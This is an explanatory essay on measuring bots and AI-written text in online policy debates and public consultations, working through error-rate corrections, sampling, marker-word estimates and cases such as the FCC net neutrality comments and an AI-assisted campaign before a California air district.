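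Researchers who count bots often hope for a similar balance. Pew Research Center estimated that suspected bots shared 66% of 1.2 million links posted on Twitter in the summer of 2017. Some readers tested their own accounts and found that Pew's method classified them as bots. Stefan Wojcik, one of the researchers, replied that his team wanted an accurate overall estimate and would have used a different method to judge individuals. The team had checked some accounts by hand and chosen the Botometer cut-off, 0.43, that produced the fewest mistakes.

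The cut-off with the fewest mistakes does not necessarily produce equal numbers of missed bots and wrongly flagged people. If those numbers are equal in one group, they will not be equal in another where bots are rarer.

### The correction

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a solution in 1978, and Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain how it works. Applied to bots, it starts from the fact that every flagged account is either a bot that the detector caught or a person it flagged by mistake:

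flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

or, in symbols, *p* = (*f* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1). The top of the fraction is the flagged share minus the share that the detector would flag if every account belonged to a person. The bottom is the difference between the rates at which it flags bots and people. If it flags both at the same rate, the bottom is zero and the flagged share reveals nothing about the number of bots.

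Suppose 10,000 accounts post about a state AI bill and a detector with a sensitivity of 80% flags 1,400 of them (14%). If its specificity is 95%, the true share of bots is

(0.14 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.09 / 0.75 = 12%

If 1,200 of 10,000 accounts are bots, a detector with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity would catch 960 bots and wrongly flag 440 of the 8,800 people, for a total of 1,400 flagged accounts. If its specificity were 90%, the same total would imply that 5.7% of the accounts are bots instead of 12%. At 86%, it would imply that there are no bots and all 1,400 flagged accounts belong to people. Lowering the assumed specificity by nine percentage points therefore reduces the estimate from 1,200 bots to none.

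| Sensitivity | Specificity 95% | Specificity 90% | Specificity 86% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 5.7% | 0% |
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Sensitivity matters too, especially when it is low. The bottom row is realistic for some detectors, since Botometer missed about 80% of the bots in Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's test.

Some combinations of error rates give impossible answers. For example, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 85% would put the share of bots at −1.5%. Edwards and colleagues note that such a result can mean that the error rates do not apply to the group being studied.

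### How many accounts to check

Researchers usually have to estimate specificity from a sample of known people, and a small sample can make the corrected figure almost useless. Edwards and colleagues describe an East African health study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. The correction lowered this to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from zero to nearly 10%. Most of the uncertainty arose because an earlier team had checked the test's specificity on only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. If none had tested positive, the corrected figure would have been 5.7%, and if two had, it would have been negative.

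In the AI bill example, suppose the researchers run their detector on 100 known bots and 200 known people. It catches 80 of the bots and wrongly flags 20 of the people, so the corrected share is 5.7%. Rogan and Gladen's uncertainty formula gives a 95% interval of about 0% to 11%. Testing the detector on 2,000 known people instead of 200 would narrow the interval to between 3.6% and 7.8%.

Researchers who treated the two error rates as exact would report a misleadingly narrow interval of 4.7% to 6.7%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* considers four standard interval methods, three of which make that assumption. Rogan and Gladen's method does not, but it relies on an approximation that often works poorly. Researchers could instead redraw both the main sample and the checked accounts at random many times and see how much the estimate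 varies.

It may be better to skip the correction. Wu and Resnick (2024) point out in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* that a hand-labeled random sample gives an unbiased estimate without any detector. If the researchers used their 300 checks on a random sample of the 10,000 accounts and found 17 bots, the estimated share would again be 5.7%, but the interval would be 3.1% to 8.3%, less than half as wide as the interval from the corrected detector.

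A detector can still help them choose which accounts to check. Suppose they check 150 of the 1,400 flagged accounts and find 49 bots, then check 150 of the 8,600 unflagged accounts and find 2. The estimated share is

0.14 × 49/150 + 0.86 × 2/150 = 5.7%

with an interval of roughly 4% to 8%. Each bot they find among the unflagged accounts adds about 0.6 percentage points to the total, so checking only the flagged accounts would not be enough.

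### Where error rates come from

Hand-labeling a random sample of accounts from the debate itself avoids borrowing error rates from elsewhere. But human readers make errors too, and the readers in the study by Varol and colleagues often disagreed with each other even before ChatGPT. If readers wrongly classify 5% of real people as bots, a debate with no bots will appear to have 5% bots.

Labels also go out of date. Researchers who label accounts in March may want to use those labels to estimate the share of bots in April. Wu and Resnick describe two assumptions that would allow this. One is that bots and people each get the same range of scores as before, and only the mix of the two changes. The Rogan-Gladen correction makes a version of this assumption. The other assumption is that an account with a given score is as likely to be a bot in April as it was in March.

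Wu and Resnick tested both assumptions on simulated data with known answers. With a weak classifier and the wrong assumption, they estimated 98% when the true figure was 33%, and 24% when it was 60%. With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption led to errors of only about 3 and 7 percentage points. The first assumption seems more natural for bots, because the software running an account shapes how it behaves. It would fail if operators switched to language models in April and their bots began to score like people.

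Researchers can also measure sensitivity using lists of known fakes, such as accounts a platform has removed or a court has identified, but only for the kinds of fakes already caught.

Researchers can avoid that limit by buying fake engagement themselves. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did this in 2025, in the latest of a series of NATO experiments that began in 2019. They set up 28 accounts to publish posts and ordered packages such as 100 likes or 1,000 views from ten sellers. They report a cost of €252, less than one cent for each fake account they identified, but they give the same total for a separate test with paid adverts.

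Five weeks after the purchase, the platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in the 2024 experiment. The rate was 82% on X, 39% on Facebook, 22% on Instagram and 4% on TikTok. These figures are in effect each platform's sensitivity to this kind of fake account. If a campaign used the same number of fake accounts on X and TikTok, counting removals would make it look about 20 times as large on X.

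Running a bot detector on the purchased accounts would measure its sensitivity to them, but not its specificity. Measuring specificity requires accounts known to belong to people, such as the voters whom Yang and colleagues identified from their photos. Checking those photos took one researcher about 30 hours. People who post voting selfies may not resemble people who argue about AI, however, and image generators have since made such photos easier to fake.

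Purchased accounts may also differ from the bots in a debate about AI policy. Cyabra's analysis in the NATO report contrasts ordinary spam bots with newer accounts that use AI. The newer accounts comment under posts by journalists and influencers, match the tone of the conversation, and interact less with each other. But some of the purchased accounts on X had reposted criticism of the EU's Digital Services Act, so sellers already use similar accounts in arguments over technology regulation.

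If a detector catches 80% of spam bots but only 5% of AI-run accounts, and a debate has equal numbers of both, its real sensitivity is 42.5%. In the AI bill example, with a specificity of 95%, the true share of bots would be 24%, but researchers who had measured sensitivity only on purchased spam bots would report 12%.

### When errors differ between the two sides

The correction can make a comparison between supporters and opponents worse if the detector makes more mistakes on one side. Account age is one possible cause. In Katyal's data, bots were on average about two years newer than human accounts, so if many residents first join a platform to oppose a data center, their campaign could look more automated than the company's established defenders.

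Suppose 5% of the accounts on each side of an AI bill are bots. The detector catches 80% of the bots on both sides, but its specificity is 95% for opponents and 88% for supporters, many of whom are new to the platform. If the two sides have equal numbers of accounts, its overall specificity is 91.5%.

| | Opponents | Supporters |
|---|---|---|
| True share of bots | 5% | 5% |
| Flagged share | 8.75% | 15.4% |
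| Corrected with the overall specificity | 0.3% | 9.7% |
| Corrected with each side's own specificity | 5% | 5% |

Correcting with the overall specificity raises the supporters' apparent rate of automation from nearly twice the opponents' rate to almost 30 times it. Edwards and colleagues recommend using separate error rates for each group when they differ. For a debate about AI, that means checking enough accounts on each side to estimate its error rates, which roughly doubles the work.

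### Heavy posters and the step from accounts to posts

Many studies collect posts first and then look up the accounts that wrote them, which makes heavy posters more likely to be included. Yang and colleagues studied tweets about the 2018 US midterms. When they sampled accounts in proportion to how many tweets each had posted, over 65% of the accounts had posted more than 100 political tweets, compared with 12% or less when every account had an equal chance of selection.

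The accounts sampled by tweet were also more conservative, so sampling this way in an AI debate could distort the apparent size of each side as well as the share of bots. Researchers can correct for this by weighting each account by one divided by its number of posts. In the earlier example of 100 accounts, this weighting would bring the share of bots in a sample drawn by post from 38% back to 3%.

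Correcting the share of accounts that are automated does not give the share of posts, because the people whom a detector wrongly flags may post more than others. Suppose 100 people take part in a debate with no bots. The detector wrongly flags 10 of them, who post five times each, while the other 90 post once each. The flagged accounts wrote 50 of the 140 posts, or 36%. The detector's specificity is therefore 90% for accounts but 64% for posts, and correcting the share of posts requires the 64% figure.

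Pew's count has this weakness because the researchers chose their cut-off by checking accounts but reported a share of links. When they repeated the analysis without the verified accounts they had classified as bots, the result barely changed. Large news organizations are therefore unlikely to have caused the high figure, but unverified people who post many links could have.

### BotPercent

*BotPercent* (Tan, Feng and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct attempt to estimate the share of bots in a community. It trains several detectors, which use an account's profile, posts or connections to other accounts, on public collections with more than 1.2 million accounts in total. It then calibrates each detector, adjusting its scores so that, for example, about 80% of the accounts rated 80% likely to be bots would be bots. Finally, it combines the adjusted scores and counts the accounts that are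 more likely to be bots than people.

Tan and colleagues tested BotPercent on ten Twitter communities in which half the accounts were labeled as bots. It classified only 73% of accounts correctly, but it overestimated the share of bots by 3.9%, compared with 23.8% without calibration. This is good evidence that a mediocre detector can produce an accurate total. The test was easier than a live debate, though, because the communities came from TwiBot-22, one of the collections used for training.

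The error rates also appear to have changed outside that test. If half the accounts are bots, a detector that misclassifies 27% of accounts but still gets the number of bots about right must wrongly flag roughly a quarter of the people. At that rate, it would report at least about 25% bots in any community. But when Tan and colleagues applied BotPercent to accounts tweeting about immigration and healthcare between 2012 and 2022, they estimated that bots averaged less than 7% of accounts for both topics. They also report accurate results for test communities with only 10% bots, which would be impossible with the same error rates. BotPercent may well have been more accurate on the live data, but nobody can calculate a correction without labeled accounts from those debates.

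Its best-known result concerns two polls that Elon Musk ran on Twitter in 2022, on whether to reinstate Donald Trump and whether Musk should step down as chief executive. Tan and colleagues estimated that about 8% to 14% of the accounts that had liked, shared or commented on the polls were bots, and suggested that bots could have changed the outcomes. But they could not see who had voted. The second poll ended 57.5% to 42.5%, so even if bots had cast 14% of the votes, all for the winning side, removing them would have left that side narrowly ahead. The first poll was closer, at 51.8% to 48.2%, and bots casting 8% of the votes could have decided it.

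Direct successors to BotPercent are hard to find. Wu and Resnick offer a more general method for this kind of estimate, but they applied it to toxic comments. Botometer's developers wrote in Nieman Lab (2022) that estimating the percentage of bots on Twitter had become very difficult and arguing over its accuracy might miss the point.

### What a published estimate should state

Changing the unit, population or period of an estimate can change the answer, so all three need to be stated. In *Should we agree to disagree about Twitter's bot problem?*, Varol (2022) made three estimates from one archive of tweets from the summer of 2021. Among accounts that still existed in 2022, 8.6% were likely bots. The figure was about 16.5% when he scored accounts using their profiles from when they tweeted and included accounts that later disappeared. Counting every deleted account as a bot raised it to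 about 20%. Twitter's own estimate of 5% covered daily users, including people who only read.

Researchers should also report the detector's sensitivity and specificity, the number and origin of the accounts used to measure them, and an interval for the estimate that includes the uncertainty in both rates. If they compare two sides, they should report separate figures for each. The interval covers only sampling error, so they should also show how the estimate changes under other plausible error rates.

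For the AI bill, an adequate statement might read: "Of the 10,000 accounts that posted about the bill on X in March 2026, we estimate that 5.7% were automated (95% interval: 0% to 11%). Our detector flagged 14% of the accounts. We tested it on accounts from the same debate, where it caught 80 of 100 known bots and wrongly flagged 20 of 200 known people. If it catches only half of the bots, the estimate rises to 10%."

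## Whether the share of AI-written posts can be measured

Researchers can also use word frequencies, rather than account data, to estimate the share of AI-written text in a large collection, even if they can't tell whether AI wrote any particular post. A single post that calls an AI bill "pivotal" is hardly evidence that a chatbot wrote it, because people use the word too. But if the word suddenly appears three times as often across 10,000 posts, language models probably wrote some of them.

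### Estimating a share from word frequencies

Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, treated a collection of text as a mixture of human and AI writing. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability that a person would write sentence *x*, *Q*(*x*) the probability that a model would, and α the AI-written share. The probability of finding *x* in the collection is then

(1 − α) *P*(*x*) + α *Q*(*x*)

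The method picks the value of α that makes the whole collection most probable. Liang and colleagues estimated *P* from peer reviews that scientists had written for an AI conference before ChatGPT existed, and *Q* from reviews they had a language model write under the same instructions. To simplify the problem, they recorded only which adjectives each sentence contained.

With a single word, the calculation fits on one line. Suppose a marker word (one that models overuse) occurs in 0.2% of human posts, 2% of AI-written posts and 0.56% of the posts about an AI bill. Then

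α = (0.56 − 0.2) / (2 − 0.2) = 0.36 / 1.8 = 20%

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction again, with the word as a very weak detector (2% sensitivity, 99.8% specificity). Such a detector needs a lot of text. The word would appear in only 56 of 10,000 posts, and chance alone would give a 95% interval of about 12% to 28% for the AI-written share. Using many words at once narrows this interval.

Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI-written reviews whose proportions they knew. Its estimates were within 2.4 percentage points of the true share, while the best single-text detector they tried was off by up to 11.2 points. They then estimated that 10.6% of sentences in reviews submitted to the conference in its 2024 round were AI-written. Their estimate for the previous round, before ChatGPT, was 1.6%, although the true figure was presumably close to zero.

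The estimate barely rose when ChatGPT corrected a review's grammar, but when a model expanded a reviewer's bullet points into paragraphs, the estimate rose about as much as if the model had written the whole review. If someone jots down three objections to an AI bill and asks a chatbot to write them up, the post would therefore probably count as AI-written.

### When the words change

The 20% estimate depends on both reference rates staying the same. The table shows the AI share that the observed 0.56% of posts would imply under other rates.

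| | Models use the word in 2% of posts | Models use it in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| People use it in 0.2% of posts | 20% | 45% |
| People use it in 0.3% | 15% | 37% |
| People use it in 0.4% | 10% | 27% |

A researcher who still uses old human and AI rates for a word will overestimate the share of AI-written posts if people have since adopted the word, and underestimate it if models have since dropped it.

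Marker words have changed quickly. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) found that 30 of 80 such terms became less common in academic articles in 2025. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which examined papers from a computing conference, found that 11 of 17 markers had more than doubled by 2024 but only six were still that common in 2026. It attributes the decline mainly to newer models that no longer overuse the words. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" and "intricate" began to decline just after researchers publicly identified them in spring 2024, which suggests that users, rather than newer models, caused the change.

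People may also have picked up some of these words from chatbots. According to *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024), "delve" became more common in conversational science and technology podcasts after ChatGPT's release and then fell back, while "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed elevated. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found no significant rise in the use of "delve" in unscripted speech. It also cautions that nobody can observe how speech would have changed without chatbots.

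Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, measured how much this uncertainty matters. They estimated that 54% of 2025 papers carried traces of a language model if astronomers' own use of the marker words had kept rising at its pre-2020 pace, and about 80% if it had stopped rising in 2020. They also found that AI-assisted papers used the markers at 3.5 times the normal rate in 2023 but only 1.5 times by 2026. A method that assumed a constant rate would have counted some of that drop as a decline in AI use.

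Saad and Ting could track the fading because 392 papers included a statement that a model had been used. Social media users have no comparable custom. There are also no posts about a 2026 AI bill from before ChatGPT to show how often people use the markers without AI, and several markers on Saad and Ting's list, such as "robust" and "comprehensive", are ordinary policy vocabulary. If supporters who want "robust safeguards" use a marker in 0.38% of the posts they write without AI, a researcher who assumes a human rate of 0.2% will conclude that models wrote 10% of those posts. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) examines the same problem in academic writing by comparing a pooled baseline with a separate one for each country and field.

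### Published shares

Most recent figures for social media come from detectors that score texts one at a time. Pangram, which sells one, released a browser extension in April 2026 that scans posts as people scroll. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* reports that users who agreed to share their data supplied 1,002,627 posts in about two and a half months. Pangram classified 13.8% of all items as AI-generated (*As social networks fill up with AI slop*) and about 26% of the longer ones. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* puts the share at 41% for LinkedIn posts over 250 words, and 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* puts it at roughly a third for X posts of that length. Pangram classified 98% of Reddit replies as human-written.

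The overall 13.8% depends on which sites the volunteers visited. LinkedIn supplied about a third of the items and 62% of the flagged ones, so about 26% of items were flagged on LinkedIn and 8% elsewhere. If LinkedIn had supplied a tenth of the items, the overall figure would have been just under 10%. The data also exclude posts under 50 words, including many of the replies in a political argument.

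These averages may not apply to political posts. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts for signs of AI writing and compared the fifth of users who appeared to use AI most with the fifth who appeared to use it least. Politics was the subject of 1.6% of the heavy users' posts and 5.9% of the light users'. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) found that AI-written comments in Reddit's main US politics forum peaked at 1.28% in September 2023. This figure is deliberately conservative because it covers only long comments and counts only those the detector rated at least 99% likely to be AI-written.

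*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) found that opinion pieces in three leading US papers were 6.4 times as likely as the papers' news articles to contain AI-written text. Many of the flagged pieces were by prominent public figures.

The political estimate with the clearest error check comes from Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*. They trained a classifier on older parliamentary texts and AI-written versions of them. It flagged 2.1% of the UK Parliament's written statements from the first four months of 2026, compared with 0.13% in 2021, before ChatGPT. For motions in the Swedish parliament, the share rose from 0.03% in the 2021–2022 session to 6.5% in 2025–2026. When they counted any text with at least one flagged paragraph, the latest figures were 15.5% for the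 UK and 9.4% for Sweden, reversing the two countries' order.

The definition of AI-written text also helps explain a large gap between two estimates for the web. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) found "significant signs of AI authorship" on 10% of pages sampled in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 24% in August. Both studies drew pages from the same public archive and used an open detector from Pangram. But Visokay and colleagues tried to count every page with AI-edited text, left out very short pages, and corrected for the detectors' errors, partly by running them on pages from before 2022. Pew covered only English pages, which should have raised its figure, because Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

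### Short posts, edited posts and second-language writers

Short posts give detectors less evidence. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three openly available methods on passages of 10 to 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), allowing each to flag 5% of human passages. The best method caught 59% of AI passages at 200 tokens, 22% at 50 and 11% at 10. With its threshold set on 200-token passages, the same method flagged 29% of 10-token human passages. Another detector, RADAR, flagged 61% of 50-word human texts at a threshold meant to flag 1%, according to *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026).

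The Rogan-Gladen correction is as sensitive to small changes in the error rates here as it is for bot counts. Suppose the best of Janga and Zhan's detectors flags 8% of a set of 50-token posts about an AI bill. With the error rates they measured, including a 5% false positive rate, the corrected AI share is 18%. If the detector actually flags 4% of human posts, the corrected share is 23%, and if it flags 6%, the share is 13%.

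Other detectors perform better. *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) trained classifiers on social media posts, and the best one's AUC was only about 7.5% higher for texts of more than 150 characters than for texts of 50. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) found that the strongest commercial language models now match specially trained detectors and almost never flag human documents as AI-written. This is good evidence against the older view that single-text detection is hopeless, although error rates on documents such as news articles may not hold for one-line replies.

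An operator can also make detection harder by privately fine-tuning the model that writes the posts. *When Detection Fails* reports tests on 505,159 AI-generated posts about 11 controversial topics. Detectors could identify the posts when researchers knew which models had written them, but did far worse when the operator had privately fine-tuned a model. A count of AI-written posts may therefore miss the best-prepared campaign, and it may also include posts by ordinary people who use ChatGPT.

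Whether AI-edited text counts as AI-written is partly a matter of definition. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) had AI polish abstracts that it treated as human-written. Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of the polished abstracts, and GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 38% to 49%. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of fully AI-written versions that had been reworked by software designed to disguise AI writing. Researchers can add a "mixed" category for edited text, but *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that counting this category as AI use greatly increased false positives on essays from before ChatGPT.

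Detectors have been especially prone to false positives, or labeling human writing as AI-written, when people write in a second language. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers, but cautions that the result may not apply to current systems. In *Style as a Confound* (2026), Janga and Zhan tested 13 detectors on more than 135,000 pairs of academic manuscripts and their professionally edited versions, and found false-positive rates ranging from 0% to 100%. If one side of a debate over AI rules has more second-language writers, its posts could look heavily AI-written with one detector and entirely human with another.

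### From AI-written to automated

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not measure how many posts come from automated accounts, because people also use AI to write their own posts. In October 2023, the petition site Change.org fully launched a tool in the US, Britain and Canada that drafts a petition from a short description. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, estimated that AI wrote more than half of the petitions started with access to the tool over the next eleven weeks. Yet the number of people writing petitions stayed within the range expected from earlier trends, and the petitions were no more likely to reach ten signatures. Anyone who treated AI-written text as a sign of bots would have mistaken people's use of a new writing tool for a large rise in automation.

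Bots can also post without using AI. A bot that reposts a senator's statement or pastes a campaign slogan adds only human-written text, and one that only likes posts adds no text at all. If software posted a fraction *u* of the AI-written posts, and AI wrote a fraction *v* of the posts that software published, then

automated share of posts = α × *u* / *v*

If 20% of posts are AI-written, the share of posts that come from automated accounts depends on two other figures: the share of AI-written posts that come from automated accounts (*u*) and the share of automated accounts' posts that are AI-written (*v*). Automated accounts would produce 1.1% of all posts if *u* is 5% and *v* is 90%, but 50% if *u* is 50% and *v* is 20%. Detecting AI-written text more accurately does not settle which estimate is right, because finding *u* and *v* requires knowing who or what runs the accounts.

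As with bots, the share of posts written with AI can overstate the share of people who use it to write them. In the LinkedIn data, the authors who used AI most averaged 5.3 posts over nine months, compared with 3.9 for those who used it least. At those rates, people who wrote everything with AI could produce 20% of the posts while making up less than 16% of authors.

The share of AI-written posts does, however, set a ceiling on the share written by bots that use a language model. If a well-tested estimate finds that AI wrote 3% of the original posts opposing a bill, these bots wrote at most 3% of them. The ceiling does not cover bots that copy human text, and it is unreliable if the detector misses posts written by a privately tuned model. It also becomes less useful as ordinary people use AI more. Pangram's data suggest that AI writes a third of long posts on X, and a ceiling that high rules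 out very little.

Changes in the AI-written share over time may be more informative than the share at any one moment. If the AI-written share of posts on one side of a bill jumps from 5% to 30% in a week while the other side's share stays flat, investigators have good reason to examine the accounts behind the new posts. They may find a bot network, or several hundred real people whose advocacy group emailed them a ready-made prompt.

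## Automated comments in public consultations

Most responses to a public consultation include a name, and many include an email address. An investigator can write to the named person and ask whether they sent the response. Asking an anonymous account on X the same question is of little use, because whoever runs the account would answer it.

US agencies have to consider the substance of a comment, whoever sent it, and the law does not require them to collect or verify names, according to *Federal Rulemaking* (2021), a report by GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress. Although a consultation is not a vote, officials and journalists still count the responses, and people have worked to inflate the totals.

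### Twenty-two million comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all data the same. In 2021 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported that 18 million of them were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

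| Who produced the fake comments | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Firms hired for a broadband industry campaign | For repeal | 8.5 million |
| One college student in California | Against repeal | 7.7 million |
| Unknown | Against repeal | 1.6 million |

The student used automated software, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. BuzzFeed News' *A New Report Details A "Secret Campaign"* describes the chain of contractors behind the industry's comments. The trade group Broadband for America paid a political consultancy, which passed the work to another company, which brought in a small advertising firm to find people willing to have comments filed in their names. The firm claimed to have recruited more than 1.5 million people, but it had copied about 1.4 million names from a stolen database posted online in 2016, and most of the rest from a list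 it had supplied for a different FCC proceeding a year earlier. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly about the fraud.

Three other contractors, responsible for about 5.4 million comments, agreed to pay a total of more than $4.4 million, or roughly 80 cents a comment. Fluent accounted for 4.8 million of these comments, according to Insurance Journal (2023), which also reports smaller settlements with three more firms.

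Duplicate comments revealed the fraud early. In May 2017, data scientist Jeffrey Fossett found one comment against the net neutrality rules that somebody had filed 440,000 times, apparently under the names of real people taken from hacked email lists. Fortune (2017) reported that it made up almost 40% of the 1.1 million comments received by then. Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* later examined the whole docket and found that only 6% of comments were unique. About 57% used a temporary email address or one that appeared on at least one other comment. The address example@example.com appeared 7,513 times.

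Pew also looked at when the comments arrived. On May 24 the FCC received 86,237 comments in a single second, no two of them identical. They shared a template in which many phrases had several alternatives, so one comment described Obama's policy "to take over the web" and another described the previous administration's policy "to control the Internet". Software could therefore vary the wording of comments years before ChatGPT, and in this case the timing revealed that it had.

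Timing is a poor guide to whether the senders were real, though. The largest burst was 475,482 comments in one second on July 19, nearly all of them based on text from a site that supported the rules. An advocacy group can collect comments from real people all week and upload them together, and Pew pointed out that there is nothing inherently wrong with filing in bulk. The 18 million is therefore a count of inauthentic comments, not automated ones. Software must have delivered nearly all of those 18 million, since nobody types millions of comments by hand, but it also delivered many genuine comments.

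Removing the fake comments from only one side would have made the result worse, because most of the apparent majority would have been fake. Without the 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, 13.5 million comments would have remained, and at least 69% of them would have supported the rules. Without the 9.3 million fake comments for the rules, 12.7 million would have remained, and at least 67% would have supported repeal.

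### Asking the people named

Techdirt's *Two Separate Studies Show That The Vast Majority Of People Who Said…* describes two 2017 surveys that asked people whether they had written the comments attributed to them. The Wall Street Journal contacted 2,757 people, and 72% said they had not posted the comment. Startup Policy Lab emailed a random sample of 450,000 commenters, quoted the comment and asked for a yes or no. Among those who replied, 88% of the supposed supporters of repeal denied writing it, compared with 4% of the supposed supporters of net neutrality.

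The 88% fits what investigators later found, but the 4% is far too low as an estimate of the share of comments supporting the rules that were fake. By the attorney general's figures, that share was at least 69% (9.3 million of at most 13.5 million comments).

The fake comments for repeal used real people's email addresses, so the survey reached those people, and they complained. Many of the fake comments against repeal used invented or disposable addresses, and the survey emails bounced. Pew had counted more than 8 million comments with addresses from services whose accounts disappear within hours. Surveying the named senders is therefore very good at exposing impersonation, but it can miss invented people completely unless someone also counts the bounced emails.

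GAO did a more careful survey of comments that ten federal agencies received between 2013 and 2017. It drew random samples of comments with email addresses and sent each person two questions, according to regreport.info's *Did you say that?* (2019). Depending on the agency, 48% to 87% of commenters confirmed their comments and 5% to 30% said they had not made them, with a margin of error of nine percentage points or less.

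No agency had more than 30% denials, so at the agency where only 48% confirmed, at least 22% of people must have given neither answer. GAO asked in 2019 about comments that could be six years old, and some people had probably forgotten, which may also explain some of the denials. The results don't cover comments without an email address, which were the majority at eight of the ten agencies.

### The air district and CiviClick

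The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in Orange County and much of the Los Angeles area. In June 2025 its board considered rules to put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The board's agenda items usually attract fewer than six public comments. This one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation that Government Technology republished as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. The board rejected the rules 7 to 5.

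The emails had come through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but did not say who had paid for it. He told the newspaper that CiviClick had made it easy for residents to voice their concerns. CiviClick did not respond to the newspaper, but its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, had earlier told a trade magazine that the company contacted more than half a million people in the region from its own database. If each sender wrote once, about 4% of those contacted responded, which does not sound impossible for a genuine campaign about the cost of replacing a furnace.

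The district's staff were suspicious, and its cybersecurity team wrote to roughly 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent an email and three said they knew nothing about it. The district said it had too few replies to draw a conclusion.

The headline on the republished article goes further than the reporting, which says it is unclear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick's website offers AI help with writing letters, but the district's check could only show whether people had authorized the emails, not who or what had written them.

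Whether the emails changed the vote is also uncertain. District insiders told the Times that they almost certainly influenced the decision. *A.I. Pollution in the Air — and the Public Comments*, a post on the environmental lawyers' blog Legal Planet, reports that many board members cited concerned citizens when they explained their votes. The rules would have passed if two members had changed sides. But the board was under other pressure. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, by Klink's count, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge in court any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

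A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business-backed coalition used another platform, Speak4, to email board members of the local air district. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least 10 of the emails were sent in people's names without their consent, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club campaigned for the clean air rules, so it is not a neutral source, but the count comes from the newspaper.

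### How many replies would have been enough

Three denials out of five is 60%, but with so few replies the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 95%. GAO's results show how little that proves. Suppose 30% of the senders would have denied writing, the highest rate GAO found at any federal agency. Three or more denials out of five would still occur about one time in six. (This is a lenient standard if the district wrote to people soon after the emails arrived, because they had less time to forget than GAO's commenters.)

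The interval also assumes, for no particular reason, that the five people who replied were typical of the 175. Someone whose name was stolen may be more eager to reply than someone who clicked a button and moved on, and an invented person cannot reply at all. The unauthorized share could be anywhere from 2% (3 of 175), if the other 170 emails were all genuine, to 99% (173 of 175), if none of them were.

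The same reasoning gives a range for any survey of this kind. If *r* is the fraction of people who reply and *d* the fraction of replies that are denials, the unauthorized share of the sample lies between

*rd* and *rd* + (1 − *r*)

The width of the range is 1 − *r*, so contacting more people narrows it only if a larger fraction of them reply. The table keeps the denial rate at 60% and varies the response rate.

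| People contacted | Replies | Denials | Possible unauthorized share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 | 5 (3%) | 3 | 2% to 99% |
| 400 | 100 (25%) | 60 | 15% to 90% |
| 400 | 200 (50%) | 120 | 30% to 80% |
| 400 | 320 (80%) | 192 | 48% to 68% |
| 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 540 | 54% to 64% |

To show that most of the emails were unauthorized, regardless of what the people who didn't reply would have said, the district would have needed a response rate of about 90%, as in the last row. Few agencies will ever get that many people to answer an email. The minimum unauthorized share in that row is 54%, far enough above half that sampling error is unlikely to account for it.

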